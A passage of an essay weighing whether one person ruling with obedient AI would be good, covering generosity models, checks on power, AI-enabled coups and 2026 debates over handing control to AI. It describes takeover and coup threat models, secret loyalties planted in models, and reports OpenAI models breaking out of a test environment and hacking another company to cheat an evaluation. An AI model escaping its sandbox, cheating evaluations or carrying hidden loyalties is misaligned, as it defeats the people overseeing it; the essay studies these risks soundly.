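where b is how much they gain, w is how much the ruler cares about their gain compared with the ruler's own, c is what helping costs the ruler, and d is the pleasure the ruler would get from leaving them worse off. Someone who cares about strangers a thousandth as much as about themselves will rarely help them today, because the benefit has to be more than a thousand times the cost. Obedient AI would bring c close to zero, and even this person would then be generous. But it wouldn't reduce d. A ruler who enjoys being feared would enjoy it just as much with unlimited wealth, and nobody could retaliate.

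A commenter on Herd's article made a similar objection more bluntly. Most people feel temptation, the commenter wrote, and evil people are those who give in to it when the victim loses far more than they gain. The commenter found little comfort in the idea that such people would hurt us only for fun or profit. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter and that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism. The point about profit is convincing. The point about empathy is a claim about how often d is large, and the evidence on who rises to power is too weak to settle it.

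### One king, two countries

Herd's article grew out of a debate with someone who writes online as cousin_it. The two privately exchanged drafts for about a month, each revising to answer the other, and they still disagreed when they published.

cousin_it thinks people generally fare worse when their ruler has more power over them and is less accountable. Leopold II treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so his character alone can't explain the difference. Belgium had a parliament, while the Congo was for years his personal possession. The comparison is good because the ruler was the same in both places, but other conditions differed too. The Congo had rubber, and racism made it easier for Europeans to ignore what was happening there.

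Herd could answer that AI would remove the need for rubber. cousin_it replies that being useless to a ruler is not much safer than being useful. The early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans, but that didn't protect them, because settlers wanted their land. Greed was still the motive there, but cousin_it also worries that a ruler with land to spare might decide to fill it with new creatures more pleasing than us.

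Readers of the Forethought article disagreed about whether a ruler would want to keep other people around. One thought so, because nearly all our desires beyond physical comfort are about other people, whether we want them to love us or fear us. Another expected AI companions to be funnier, kinder and more attractive than humans, which would leave an uncaring ruler with no reason to keep us.

A ruler with good intentions could also do great harm. cousin_it imagines one who forces gay people into conversion therapy, or who tries to create a new kind of human being, as Soviet ideologists hoped to. A wise AI might talk the ruler out of it, but rulers have always liked advisers who agree with them, and this ruler could order an AI that does. Herd thinks a ruler is unlikely to end up with a flattering AI by accident, because the ruler would have to tell it to flatter and would remember having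 done so. But Herd concedes that people avoid those who ask them painful questions, and that this habit could lead a ruler to ask for flattery.

### Would centuries of safety make a ruler better?

Several commenters on the debate doubted the fourth step of Herd's argument. One argued that moral progress often comes from discomfort, such as hardship or the feeling that something is wrong with one's life, and that a ruler who could have any pleasure on request might never feel it. The commenter imagined a three-year-old with unlimited power whose mind would mature only if the child asked for it. The child would probably not become the best version of themselves, and an adult might not either.

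Another reader pointed out that many people are already physically safe but still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might keep trying to control opinion. Herd agreed this was a real concern, but thought the simplest way to win people's approval would be to give them what they want.

Unlimited time doesn't guarantee a good result even if the ruler does keep changing. Suppose that each year there is a small chance, g, that the ruler makes a wise decision that permanently improves the future, and another small chance, h, that the ruler makes a foolish one that permanently spoils it. The chance that the wise decision comes first is

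g/(g + h)

If g is 2% and h is 1%, the future goes well about 67% of the time. Waiting longer doesn't help, because it also gives the ruler more time to make an irreversible mistake, such as asking the AI to remove their capacity for doubt.

The AI could also influence which decision comes first. If its developers trained it to point out contradictions in the ruler's beliefs, the ruler might become more consistent. But the same commenter noted that an AI could just as truthfully tell the ruler that they would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian or a Scientologist, or as a follower of some ideology the AI invented. After a century, much of what looked like the ruler's character might then have come from the engineers who trained the AI.

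Herd replied that the argument doesn't depend on anyone's values changing, because the average person's present values, combined with great power and intelligence, would already produce good results. This differs from the article's central point, that long reflection matters more than the values a ruler starts with. Herd's argument is better because it doesn't predict how a mind would develop over centuries. But it makes the choice of ruler matter more, because we could no longer count on reflection to improve a bad ruler's values.

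Herd and cousin_it agree that the struggle for power tends to favour bad people and make them worse, but they draw opposite conclusions. Herd sees this as a reason to want the struggle over quickly, with one winner. cousin_it expects that if several rulers compete, those who spend the least on ordinary people will win, but would still rather spread AI among many people than leave it to a few rulers. cousin_it thinks defences would improve along with weapons, so that one person's AI could cure a virus that somebody else had made in a basement. Herd answers that defence would have to win against every weapon anyone might invent, which is a lot to rely on. Both would rather see AI that acts on good values of its own, or no such AI at all.

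### A small chance of extreme cruelty

Herd's figures sound reassuring, but whether they are depends on how bad the worst outcomes would be. Count a good outcome as +1 and a very bad one as −k, and let p be the chance of the very bad one. The expected value of handing power to one person is

(1 − p) − p × k

which is negative whenever k is greater than (1 − p)/p.

| Chance of a very bad outcome | Expected value is negative if that outcome is more than |
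|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times as bad as a good one is good |
| 5% | 19 times as bad |
| 10% | 9 times as bad |

With a 5% chance of disaster, the gamble is bad if the disaster is more than 19 times as bad as success is good (k > 19). Herd's range for that chance, 1% to 10%, moves the threshold from 99 down to 9. People disagree about whether k is above the threshold. Some think even a hundred happy lives couldn't make up for one of continual torture. Others think happiness could become as intense as suffering, in which case k might be close to 1. A cruel ruler might also use only part of the resources for cruelty. If that part were a tenth and the ruler wasted the rest, k would reach 19 only if each unit used for cruelty were 190 times as bad as a well-used unit is good.

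Suppose a mediocre ruler keeps everyone comfortable but achieves only a tenth of what was possible, for a value of 0.1. Replacing that ruler with a good one gains 0.9. If k is 19, replacing a cruel ruler with a good one gains 20, about 22 times as much, and replacing a cruel ruler with a mediocre one gains 19.1. On these numbers, anyone choosing between candidates should care much more about avoiding a cruel ruler than about getting a good one instead of a mediocre one.

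Mediocre rulers may be far more common, though. If 80% of possible rulers are mediocre and 5% are cruel, mediocrity lowers the expected value by 0.72 (80% of 0.9) and cruelty lowers it by 1 (5% of 20), so the two problems are of similar size. If k is only 1, cruelty lowers it by 0.1 and mediocrity is a much bigger problem. Widespread mediocrity also makes the original gamble worse. If every ruler who isn't cruel is mediocre, a 5% chance of cruelty makes the expected value negative once k is above 1.9.

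### What seizing power reveals

The 5% applies to someone who happens to end up in charge. We should expect someone who seizes control of the world to be worse than the average candidate, because people with strong dark traits are presumably more willing to take over. Davidson makes this point in the Forethought article comparing human takeover with AI takeover.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 2% of the people who get an opportunity to seize power are extremely callous, that half of them would take it, and that only 2% of everyone else would. Then 34% of those who seize power are extremely callous. If all of these callous rulers produced very bad outcomes, the threshold of 19 would fall to about 2.

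The example is exaggerated if seizing power is only weakly related to a person's ultimate aims. Davidson thinks that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how far they respect the law and other people's freedom. Someone who badly wanted to end poverty might seize power to do so if they thought a rival was about to take over. We could infer much less about the values of someone who gained control without seizing it, for example by being president when the government's AI pulled ahead of all others.

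The same reasoning applies to an AI that takes over. Its developers must have failed to make it obedient, but they might have partly succeeded in giving it decent values. Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. Evolution often favoured selfish and cruel people, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely. An AI with strange aims might waste most of the future, but would be less likely than a human to torture people out of sadism or revenge. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer catastrophic blunders, though a human ruler who took the AI's advice could avoid them too.

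Davidson based the comparison partly on how kind and honest AI models seemed at the time, and warned that training them mostly on automatically graded tasks could change that. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company to cheat on an evaluation. This was dishonest and uncooperative, though not sadistic or vengeful, and it makes the optimism about AI values harder to share.

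Readers of the Forethought article also objected that hardly any humans want everyone to die, while an AI with unintended goals could easily cause human extinction. People might survive even a dreadful human ruler, and things might later improve. Another reader thought that Davidson's arguments, taken together, supported the opposite conclusion, that human takeover would be better on average. Davidson's conclusion seems too confident to me, because we know so little about the values of an AI that doesn't yet exist. But the comparison shows that keeping AI under human control isn't enough to make the future good.

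### How generous are people with more than they need?

Herd's third step requires people to share what they can easily spare. The dictator game, which economists use to study generosity, provides some evidence on whether they do. One person receives money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a stranger, who can't refuse or retaliate. Many people give something, though many others keep everything. This suggests that some people are generous even without fear of punishment, as Herd assumes.

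But players know that researchers will see what they do, and the amounts at stake are usually small. In Giurge and colleagues' experiment, more leaders chose selfishly when they could gain more by it.

Very rich people are closer to the case that matters. In theory, extreme wealth should make even slightly altruistic people give away nearly everything, because a second yacht adds less to life than the first, while the thousandth person helped gains as much as the first. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

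ln(x) + a × y

where x is what they spend on themselves, y is what they spend on others, and a is how much they value each dollar spent on others. They will spend money on themselves until x reaches 1/a and give away the rest. If a is one-billionth, they keep the first billion dollars. With $2 billion they give away half, and with $1 trillion they give away 99.9%.

Billionaires give away a small share of what their wealth earns. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, puts billionaires' wealth at about $16 trillion and their giving at about $50 billion a year. If their wealth earns 5% a year after inflation, they give away roughly 6% of that income. Gioino (2026), in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*, puts their total wealth at $15.1 trillion, which hardly changes the result.

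Billionaires differ greatly in how much of their wealth they give away. In 2026, Jeff Bezos donated Amazon shares worth $629 million, which was under 0.3% of his holding (John 2026, *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*). George Soros has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune (Lake 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). If rulers differed as much as these two men, the choice of ruler would greatly affect how much everyone else received.

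One year of donations is a poor measure of a person's generosity, because some people give late in life or after death. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) describes a $3.1 billion bequest from the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid seven years after he died. Founders may also keep shares instead of donating them because they want to control their companies, and a ruler whose power was secure would not have that reason to hold back. But billionaires gain admiration and sometimes tax relief by giving, and a ruler with unlimited power would need neither.

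The right test also depends on whether the amount of resources used well matters, or the share. If AI made the world economy a million times larger and the ruler gave everyone else a thousandth of it, they would together have a thousand times today's total output. That is why Herd is optimistic, and why *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that most people might be all right even under a dictator. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how close the future would come to the best one possible. By that standard, a ruler who used the other 99.9% for monuments would have wasted nearly everything. Much of the disagreement about how good a single ruler would be comes from using these two different standards.

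cousin_it rejects even the modest hope that rulers would spare us a small share, pointing out that rich societies still have homelessness they could easily prevent. This is a fair warning about people's willingness to share. It is weaker evidence about a single ruler, because ending homelessness today takes political agreement as well as money.

### Would people's values come to agree?

It would matter less who ruled if everyone would eventually want the same things. Carlsmith (2024) examines this hope in the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that an AI whose goals differed even slightly from ours would create a future containing almost nothing of value. Carlsmith asks why the same argument wouldn't apply to humans whose goals differ from each other's.

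The worry is that people who agree about ordinary cases will disagree about extreme ones. Carlsmith uses the writer Scott Alexander's comparison to the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, where all the lines share the same track in the middle, so it doesn't matter which one you take there, but they end far apart. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, would both build the same hospital today. But if they controlled the whole universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

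Carlsmith's point is that nobody has given good grounds for expecting people's values to agree. Carlsmith doesn't claim they would diverge this far, and thinks many humans would create a far better world than an AI with arbitrary goals. Carlsmith also thinks we should be wary of judging people by what they would do as absolute rulers of the universe. We live together peacefully partly because no one has that much power, so we never find out what they would do with it.

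One reader suggested that the wish for other people to get what they want doesn't become harmful when someone with great power acts on it. Two rulers who both had this wish might produce similar worlds, even if one loved opera and the other loved football. If so, the most important question about a ruler's values may be whether they leave room for other people's. But the ruler would still have to want this after learning what the others wanted.

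MacAskill and Moorhouse are also doubtful that people would converge. They mention that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would probably work out what is best and do it. They disagree, for several reasons:

- People agree today on health and wealth mainly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will have to decide what they are for.
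- We have done very little moral reflection. Two people who set off from the same place and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart.
- Past agreement sometimes came from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when the US government was pushing it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.
- The victims of past wrongs could often protest. Chickens can't, and engineers could design digital minds never to complain.

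Better advice might not help either. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their goals rather than whether those goals are wrong. Many people would also refuse to act on conclusions they would reach only after a million years of thought, just as someone buying a birthday present might ignore a proof that the money should go to a stranger.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think this holds whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there aren't, nothing would lead people who start with different values to the same conclusion. MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve only 5% to 10% of the value it could. The estimate is very uncertain and depends on the view that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the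 best.

### Bargaining instead of agreeing

When many people share power, they don't need to agree, because they can trade. Suppose one group wants a comfortable life for humans in our own galaxy and doesn't care about other galaxies, while another wants as many happy lives as possible and doesn't mind where. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes everything else, both get nearly all they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of trade is the most likely way to reach an excellent future. A small minority that cared about digital minds could offer everyone else something in return for treating those minds well, provided that doing so required little sacrifice.

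Trade of this kind works when people want different things, or want them in different places or at different times, but it works badly when both sides want all of the resources. If two groups each want to fill every galaxy with their own idea of the perfect mind, they can split the galaxies in half, but neither has anything the other would accept in exchange for its share. Groups with similar values can be the hardest to reconcile. For example, two religions may both want the universe devoted to worship but disagree about which god to worship.

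People who each care only slightly about a shared goal can also benefit from agreeing to fund it together. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on the shared goal at m times a dollar spent on their own favourite project. If N people agree to contribute a dollar each, each person gives up one dollar and gains the equivalent of N × m dollars, so the deal is worth making when N is greater than 1/m. If m is a thousandth, a ruler acting alone will never spend anything on the shared goal, but a group of more than a thousand people could all gain by agreeing to fund it. Shared power has this advantage even if the people who share it are no more altruistic than the sole ruler.

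Threats could spoil these gains. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If Bob refuses and she carries out the threat, animals suffer only because he cares about them. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for doing good. People with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so may lose the most.

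The arithmetic for threats is the same as for a cruel ruler. If people use 2% of all resources to carry out threats and use the rest well, the future is worse than nothing if each unit spent on threats is more than 49 times as bad as a well-used unit is good. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that threats may be hard to prevent, and that a majority could also ban the things a minority values most. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in depth. Researchers publish little about them, partly for fear of giving people ideas.

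### How many people should share power?

Spreading power among more rulers reduces the expected harm from cruel ones only if the others can restrain them. If 5% of possible rulers are cruel, a single ruler with control of everything has a 5% chance of being cruel. If the world is instead divided equally among a thousand rulers, each free to do anything in their own part, about 50 of them will be cruel. On average the same share of the world suffers, though a total disaster is far less likely. But if three rulers decide everything by majority vote, the chance that at least two are cruel is 0.7%, as long as their characters are unrelated.

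Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a simple model to estimate the best number of people. It assumes that most people would be satisfied with a small part of the universe. A few, whom it calls bodhisattvas, would devote themselves to filling the rest with flourishing lives of many kinds. About as many rivals would want the same resources for something incompatible. The value of the future is the share of those resources that goes to the bodhisattvas. If p is the proportion of bodhisattvas, q the proportion of rivals and N the number of people in power, the expected share works out at

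p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N)

The second part of the formula is the chance of having at least one bodhisattva or rival. The table uses the article's example of one bodhisattva and one rival in every 10,000 people. The last column adds destroyers, any one of whom could ruin everything, at an assumed rate of one in a million people.

| People sharing power | Expected share of the best possible future | With destroyers |
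|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

In this model, a single ruler almost never brings about the best future, because hardly anyone has both the right values and the commitment to act on them. Adding rulers helps until the group is likely to include such a person, and after that it mostly raises the risk of including someone who would ruin everything. The article's overall estimate is that 10,000 to a million rulers would be best. That estimate treats it as fairly unlikely that one person could ruin everything, and it leaves out fairness, so the best number is probably higher.

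The exact figures deserve little weight because the article's estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one person in four to one in a million. The model also assigns almost no value to a rich and happy world if most of the universe goes unused, so someone with Herd's more modest standard would see much less to gain from adding people.

The first few dozen people may matter for a simpler reason. A single ruler might talk only to admirers and obedient machines, whereas someone who shares power has equals who can safely disagree. This helps only if the people sharing power differ from one another. In the model, they are a random sample of humanity, but a group that seized control together would probably come from one company, one army or one president's staff, so ten such people might have little more to disagree about than one.

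## Is it better to choose good people or to limit whoever holds power?

A country can try to limit the harm untrustworthy rulers do instead of looking for trustworthy ones. James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, defended this approach in his 1788 essay Federalist No. 51. He wrote that angels would need no government, and that a government of ordinary people needs controls on itself. He relied more on rivalry than on virtue, and wanted each branch of government to have the means to resist the others and its members to have personal reasons to use them.

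The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that we should ask how to design institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He thought political philosophers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule, because we will answer "the wisest" or "the best" and have no protection when we get someone else. Elections help because they let people remove a government without bloodshed, even if voters misjudged it at first.

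The evidence that character tests and screening programmes work is weak. This supports Popper, since limits are most useful when we can't tell who is dangerous. The evidence that strong parliaments reduced the effect of a monarch's ability also supports him.

### Why limits still need good people

Limits on power depend on the people who write, enforce and suspend them. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, and Stalin's purges reached their height over the next two years. In 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opens a new OpenAI blog about free societies and AI with Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" can hold back people who want power. Popper compared institutions to fortresses, which need a good garrison as well as a good design.

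*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) gives an example of such a garrison. In August 1991 the leaders of a Soviet coup ordered a special forces unit, the Alpha Group, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. The coup's leaders had already ignored the law, so the outcome depended on the conduct of a few officers.

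Limits can also block good leaders who need to act fast. Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. If he had needed a majority's approval, they might well have stopped him from secretly promising to remove the missiles from Turkey.

In an invented example, a good ruler with unchecked power makes a country 10 points better off, and a bad one makes it 40 points worse off.

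| | Good ruler | Bad ruler | Average if half of rulers are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | +10 | −40 | −15 |
| Limits that block half of everything | +5 | −20 | −7.5 |
| Limits that block a fifth of the good and four-fifths of the harm | +8 | −8 | 0 |

Both kinds of limit make the worst outcomes less bad and the best outcomes less good. Crude limits raise the average outcome only if fewer than 80% of rulers are good. Better limits, such as courts that can stop a ruler from jailing opponents but not from building hospitals, raise it as long as no more than about 94% are good. If only 3% of rulers are bad, even the better limits lower the average slightly.

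But that result depends on how bad the worst ruler is. If an unchecked bad ruler would do 1,000 points of damage instead of 40, the better limits are worth having unless more than 99.7% of rulers are good. Anyone who thinks AI could make one person's rule permanent should therefore favour limits even if nearly all candidates are decent. Herd's opposing case for concentrated power rests mainly on the expectation that rivalry between many holders of powerful AI would be more dangerous than one ruler.

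### Orders that nobody can refuse

The Alpha Group could stop a coup because the plotters had no other way to take the building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that goes undetected while governments and armies come to depend on them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

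In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar points out that running Amazon or invading a country takes thousands of people who could refuse. AI may also replace some of the journalists, judges and civil servants who notice abuses and stop them. These checks evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and she doubts they will carry over to organisations that work much faster.

The public could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human work, it can weaken voting and consumer choice as checks on governments and companies. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies, like an autocracy that gets it from oil, needs its citizens' taxes less. Hadshar describes a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but a few owners of AI systems decide foreign policy and influence who can stand for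 office.

One objection is that almost everyone would lose from this, including most of today's elite, so they should unite to prevent it. Hadshar replies that resistance might fail because events may move too quickly, wars and unemployment may distract people, and rising wealth may buy off many who could have resisted. We can't yet say how likely that is. The argument also depends on AI being able to do nearly all the work of governing and fighting. Until it can, a would-be dictator still needs some people, though perhaps far fewer than in 1991.

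A note by Forethought argues that if a private company builds AI far ahead of everyone else's and designs it to obey the chief executive, autocracy is likely. If the AI is supposed to obey the company's governing bodies instead, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. If AI had been doing most of their work, the threat would have had little effect, and whichever side the AI obeyed would probably have won.

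Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the company's government has an army, can monitor the company, and could step in first. It still prefers that governments lead such a project, ideally a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement, because company boards weren't designed to control political power. But it concedes that a government project could concentrate power even more, since governments face fewer outside checks than companies.

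### Four remedies

One remedy is to require several people's consent for critical actions, such as changing whom an AI system obeys. Forethought illustrates the benefit with a simple sum. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and n countries would have to agree, the risk is

0.2ⁿ

With four countries, this is 0.16%. But the formula holds only if the leaders' intentions are unrelated. A 5% chance of a shock that pushes all four the same way, such as a war scare, would raise the risk to about 5%, roughly 30 times higher. Requiring every leader's consent can also block good decisions. If each leader would approve a good decision 90% of the time, all four will approve it only 66% of the time.

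Limiting whoever holds power does less harm when doing nothing is safe. A company could require several people to approve a release but let any one of them halt it. When delay is dangerous, for instance if someone is stealing a model, one person should be able to act at once and answer for it afterwards.

Outside evaluators can find problems that a company would prefer to hide, but they need enough access and somebody with the power to act on the results. Hadshar supports auditing AI models for secret loyalties, but warns that these audits address only one route to power and might just shift the opportunity from one group to another. She puts more weight on giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists AI as good as the executive's, which would help against many kinds of abuse.

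Legal protection for whistleblowers costs little and could expose a plot early. But protected employees may still keep quiet, as the missile officers at Malmstrom did about cheating, which was far less dangerous than a plot. There may also be fewer potential whistleblowers when AI does most of the work, because a chief executive could give it a secret instruction that no employee sees.

Developers could also train the AI itself to refuse, as the Alpha Group's commanders did, to help with an unlawful seizure of power. MacAskill and Davidson describe a general who asks an AI system to build a new regiment that is loyal only to him and able to break the law. An AI trained only to obey the law in its own actions might comply, because nothing forbids it to create other systems that break the law. The rule therefore has to cover the systems it helps build too.

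Copies of one AI model would probably all make the same choice, so their refusal is also a different kind of check from refusal by many people. If a coup needs 50 officers, each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it, the coup goes ahead with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. If the officers are replaced with 50 copies of a model that has a 90% chance of refusing, the coup goes ahead about 10% of the time. This example exaggerates the gap, because real coups can survive a few refusals and officers often follow each other's lead. Still, a country that used several models from different developers would be safer than one that relied on a single model.

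Legality is often unclear when it matters most. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* describes a hypothetical crisis in which a head of state gives an order that may be illegal, the branches of government disagree, and AI runs military logistics and communications. Not knowing which side the AI will obey could make the crisis worse. The article recommends settling the rules for the AI in advance with both political parties, constitutional scholars, and military leaders, and testing them on thousands of imagined crises.

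One reader of Forethought's note objected that an AI built to reject anything that would overthrow human rule has in effect already taken over. I think this goes too far if the AI only declines to help, since the Alpha Group didn't govern Russia by refusing to act. The objection is stronger against an AI that sabotages orders it considers unjust.

### The character of the machines

MacAskill and Davidson define an AI's character as the stable dispositions that shape how it handles ethically significant situations. These include how honest, obedient or cooperative it is. They think an AI's character could have as large an effect as the decisions of famous leaders, because AI systems will advise presidents, draft laws and run organisations. They cite Churchill's refusal to negotiate and Deng's market reforms, and ask us to imagine AI as each leader's closest adviser. Their example of Petrov's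 false alarm is weaker, because other people might well have caught the mistake.

MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that developers and users will leave little room for an AI's character to matter. Companies must sell what customers want, so competition may push them all towards similar products. A user determined to seize power can ignore an AI's protests, split the plan into innocent-looking tasks or retrain the model. On this view, leaders' priorities matter far more than the advice they get.

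They reply that these pressures leave gaps. Customers rarely test how a model behaves in a constitutional crisis, so a company can make it behave well there at almost no cost. Many users also don't know exactly what they want. For example, someone who asks an AI how to vote may accept several ways of thinking the question through. Early choices may last, because people's expectations and each generation of AI help shape the next generation. I find the point about rare crises convincing, but the claim that an AI's character matters as much as leadership is much less secure, because leaders can choose or replace the AI.

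AI companies currently decide what character their models have. MacAskill and Davidson liken this to choosing who gets hired for humanity's entire future workforce. A company head's character could therefore have its largest effect through a document specifying when a model should refuse, and that effect could continue after the person leaves the job.

*AI and Its Discontents*, a polemical article in Dispatches, recounts that in February 2026 the US government declared Anthropic a threat to the supply chain and barred it from government contracts, after the company had refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. Rivals, notably OpenAI, reportedly stepped in quickly. If this account is right, one company's refusal is a weak check on a government that can punish the company and buy elsewhere. MacAskill and Davidson suggest negotiating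 rules that a broad coalition of powerful groups could accept and verify. Such rules would be harder for one president or chief executive to change, but groups without power might have little influence on them.

### Should AI make the decisions?

Some people would go further and let AI direct humanity's future, a position critics call "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would tell an AI that had proved fully aligned to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo objects that we may never be able to establish that an AI is so benevolent, and that it is unclear what democracy would mean after a handover or when most of humanity would have agreed to one.

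Company heads began to dispute the idea publicly in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported on 25 November that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The report relied on unnamed sources, an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and remarks by Amodei. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, Amodei had said that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but also that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

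Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern but thinks letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug from start to finish is often desirable. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

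Those rivals had been speaking out against handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reported. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Dean Ball of OpenAI had argued in an October lecture that people in the industry accept AI rule because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he disputed that it is inevitable on the grounds that AI has put far fewer people out of work than believers would have predicted. Ball admitted that he might be wrong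 if companies run by AI began to outperform those run by people.

Observers disagree about Amodei's denial that he supports AI handover. Mowshowitz (2026, *Being Against Handoverism*) found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*) thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Lovely (2026, *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*) objects to all the AI companies because nobody voted for them to build machines that replace people.

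The executives' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. None publicly asks for AI to govern, and all sell AI that does more and more work without supervision. The harder question is whether handing over enough separate tasks amounts to handing over control. Supporters of delegation point to driverless cars, arguing that people should drive less once the cars are clearly safer. That argument works for driving because everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, but it works much less well for dividing wealth or deciding when to fight, because people disagree about the goal.

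Letting AI build AI is the most important case. Amodei accepts that limits may be necessary there and doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude, Anthropic's model, to build its successors entirely on its own. Yet The Straits Times notes that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Mowshowitz concludes that neither side has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad as handing control to AI, except not building it.

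### Taking decisions away from individuals

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a partial answer on 30 November. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to prove they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, each company head would still decide whether to comply.

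Proposals in the US Congress would give some of these decisions to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three of them, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and allow the government to block a dangerous model, so a chief executive would no longer make the final decision on release.

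- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave company heads the most freedom, because it contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government restrict how fast AI improves. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace.

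These laws would reduce some discretion and shift some to regulators. The president appoints and can dismiss the commerce secretary, so a regulator inside the Commerce Department might approve a model from a company friendly to the president and block a critic's. Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders, published reasons for its decisions and appeals to a court would make this harder, but they would also slow the regulator down.

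No national law can bind a company in another country. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. If countries made these duties binding, a company head could no longer choose to keep a dangerous incident secret, and a president could not excuse a favoured company from inspection. The compact is still only a proposal, which Britain intends to pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Heads of government would have to agree to limits on their own freedom.
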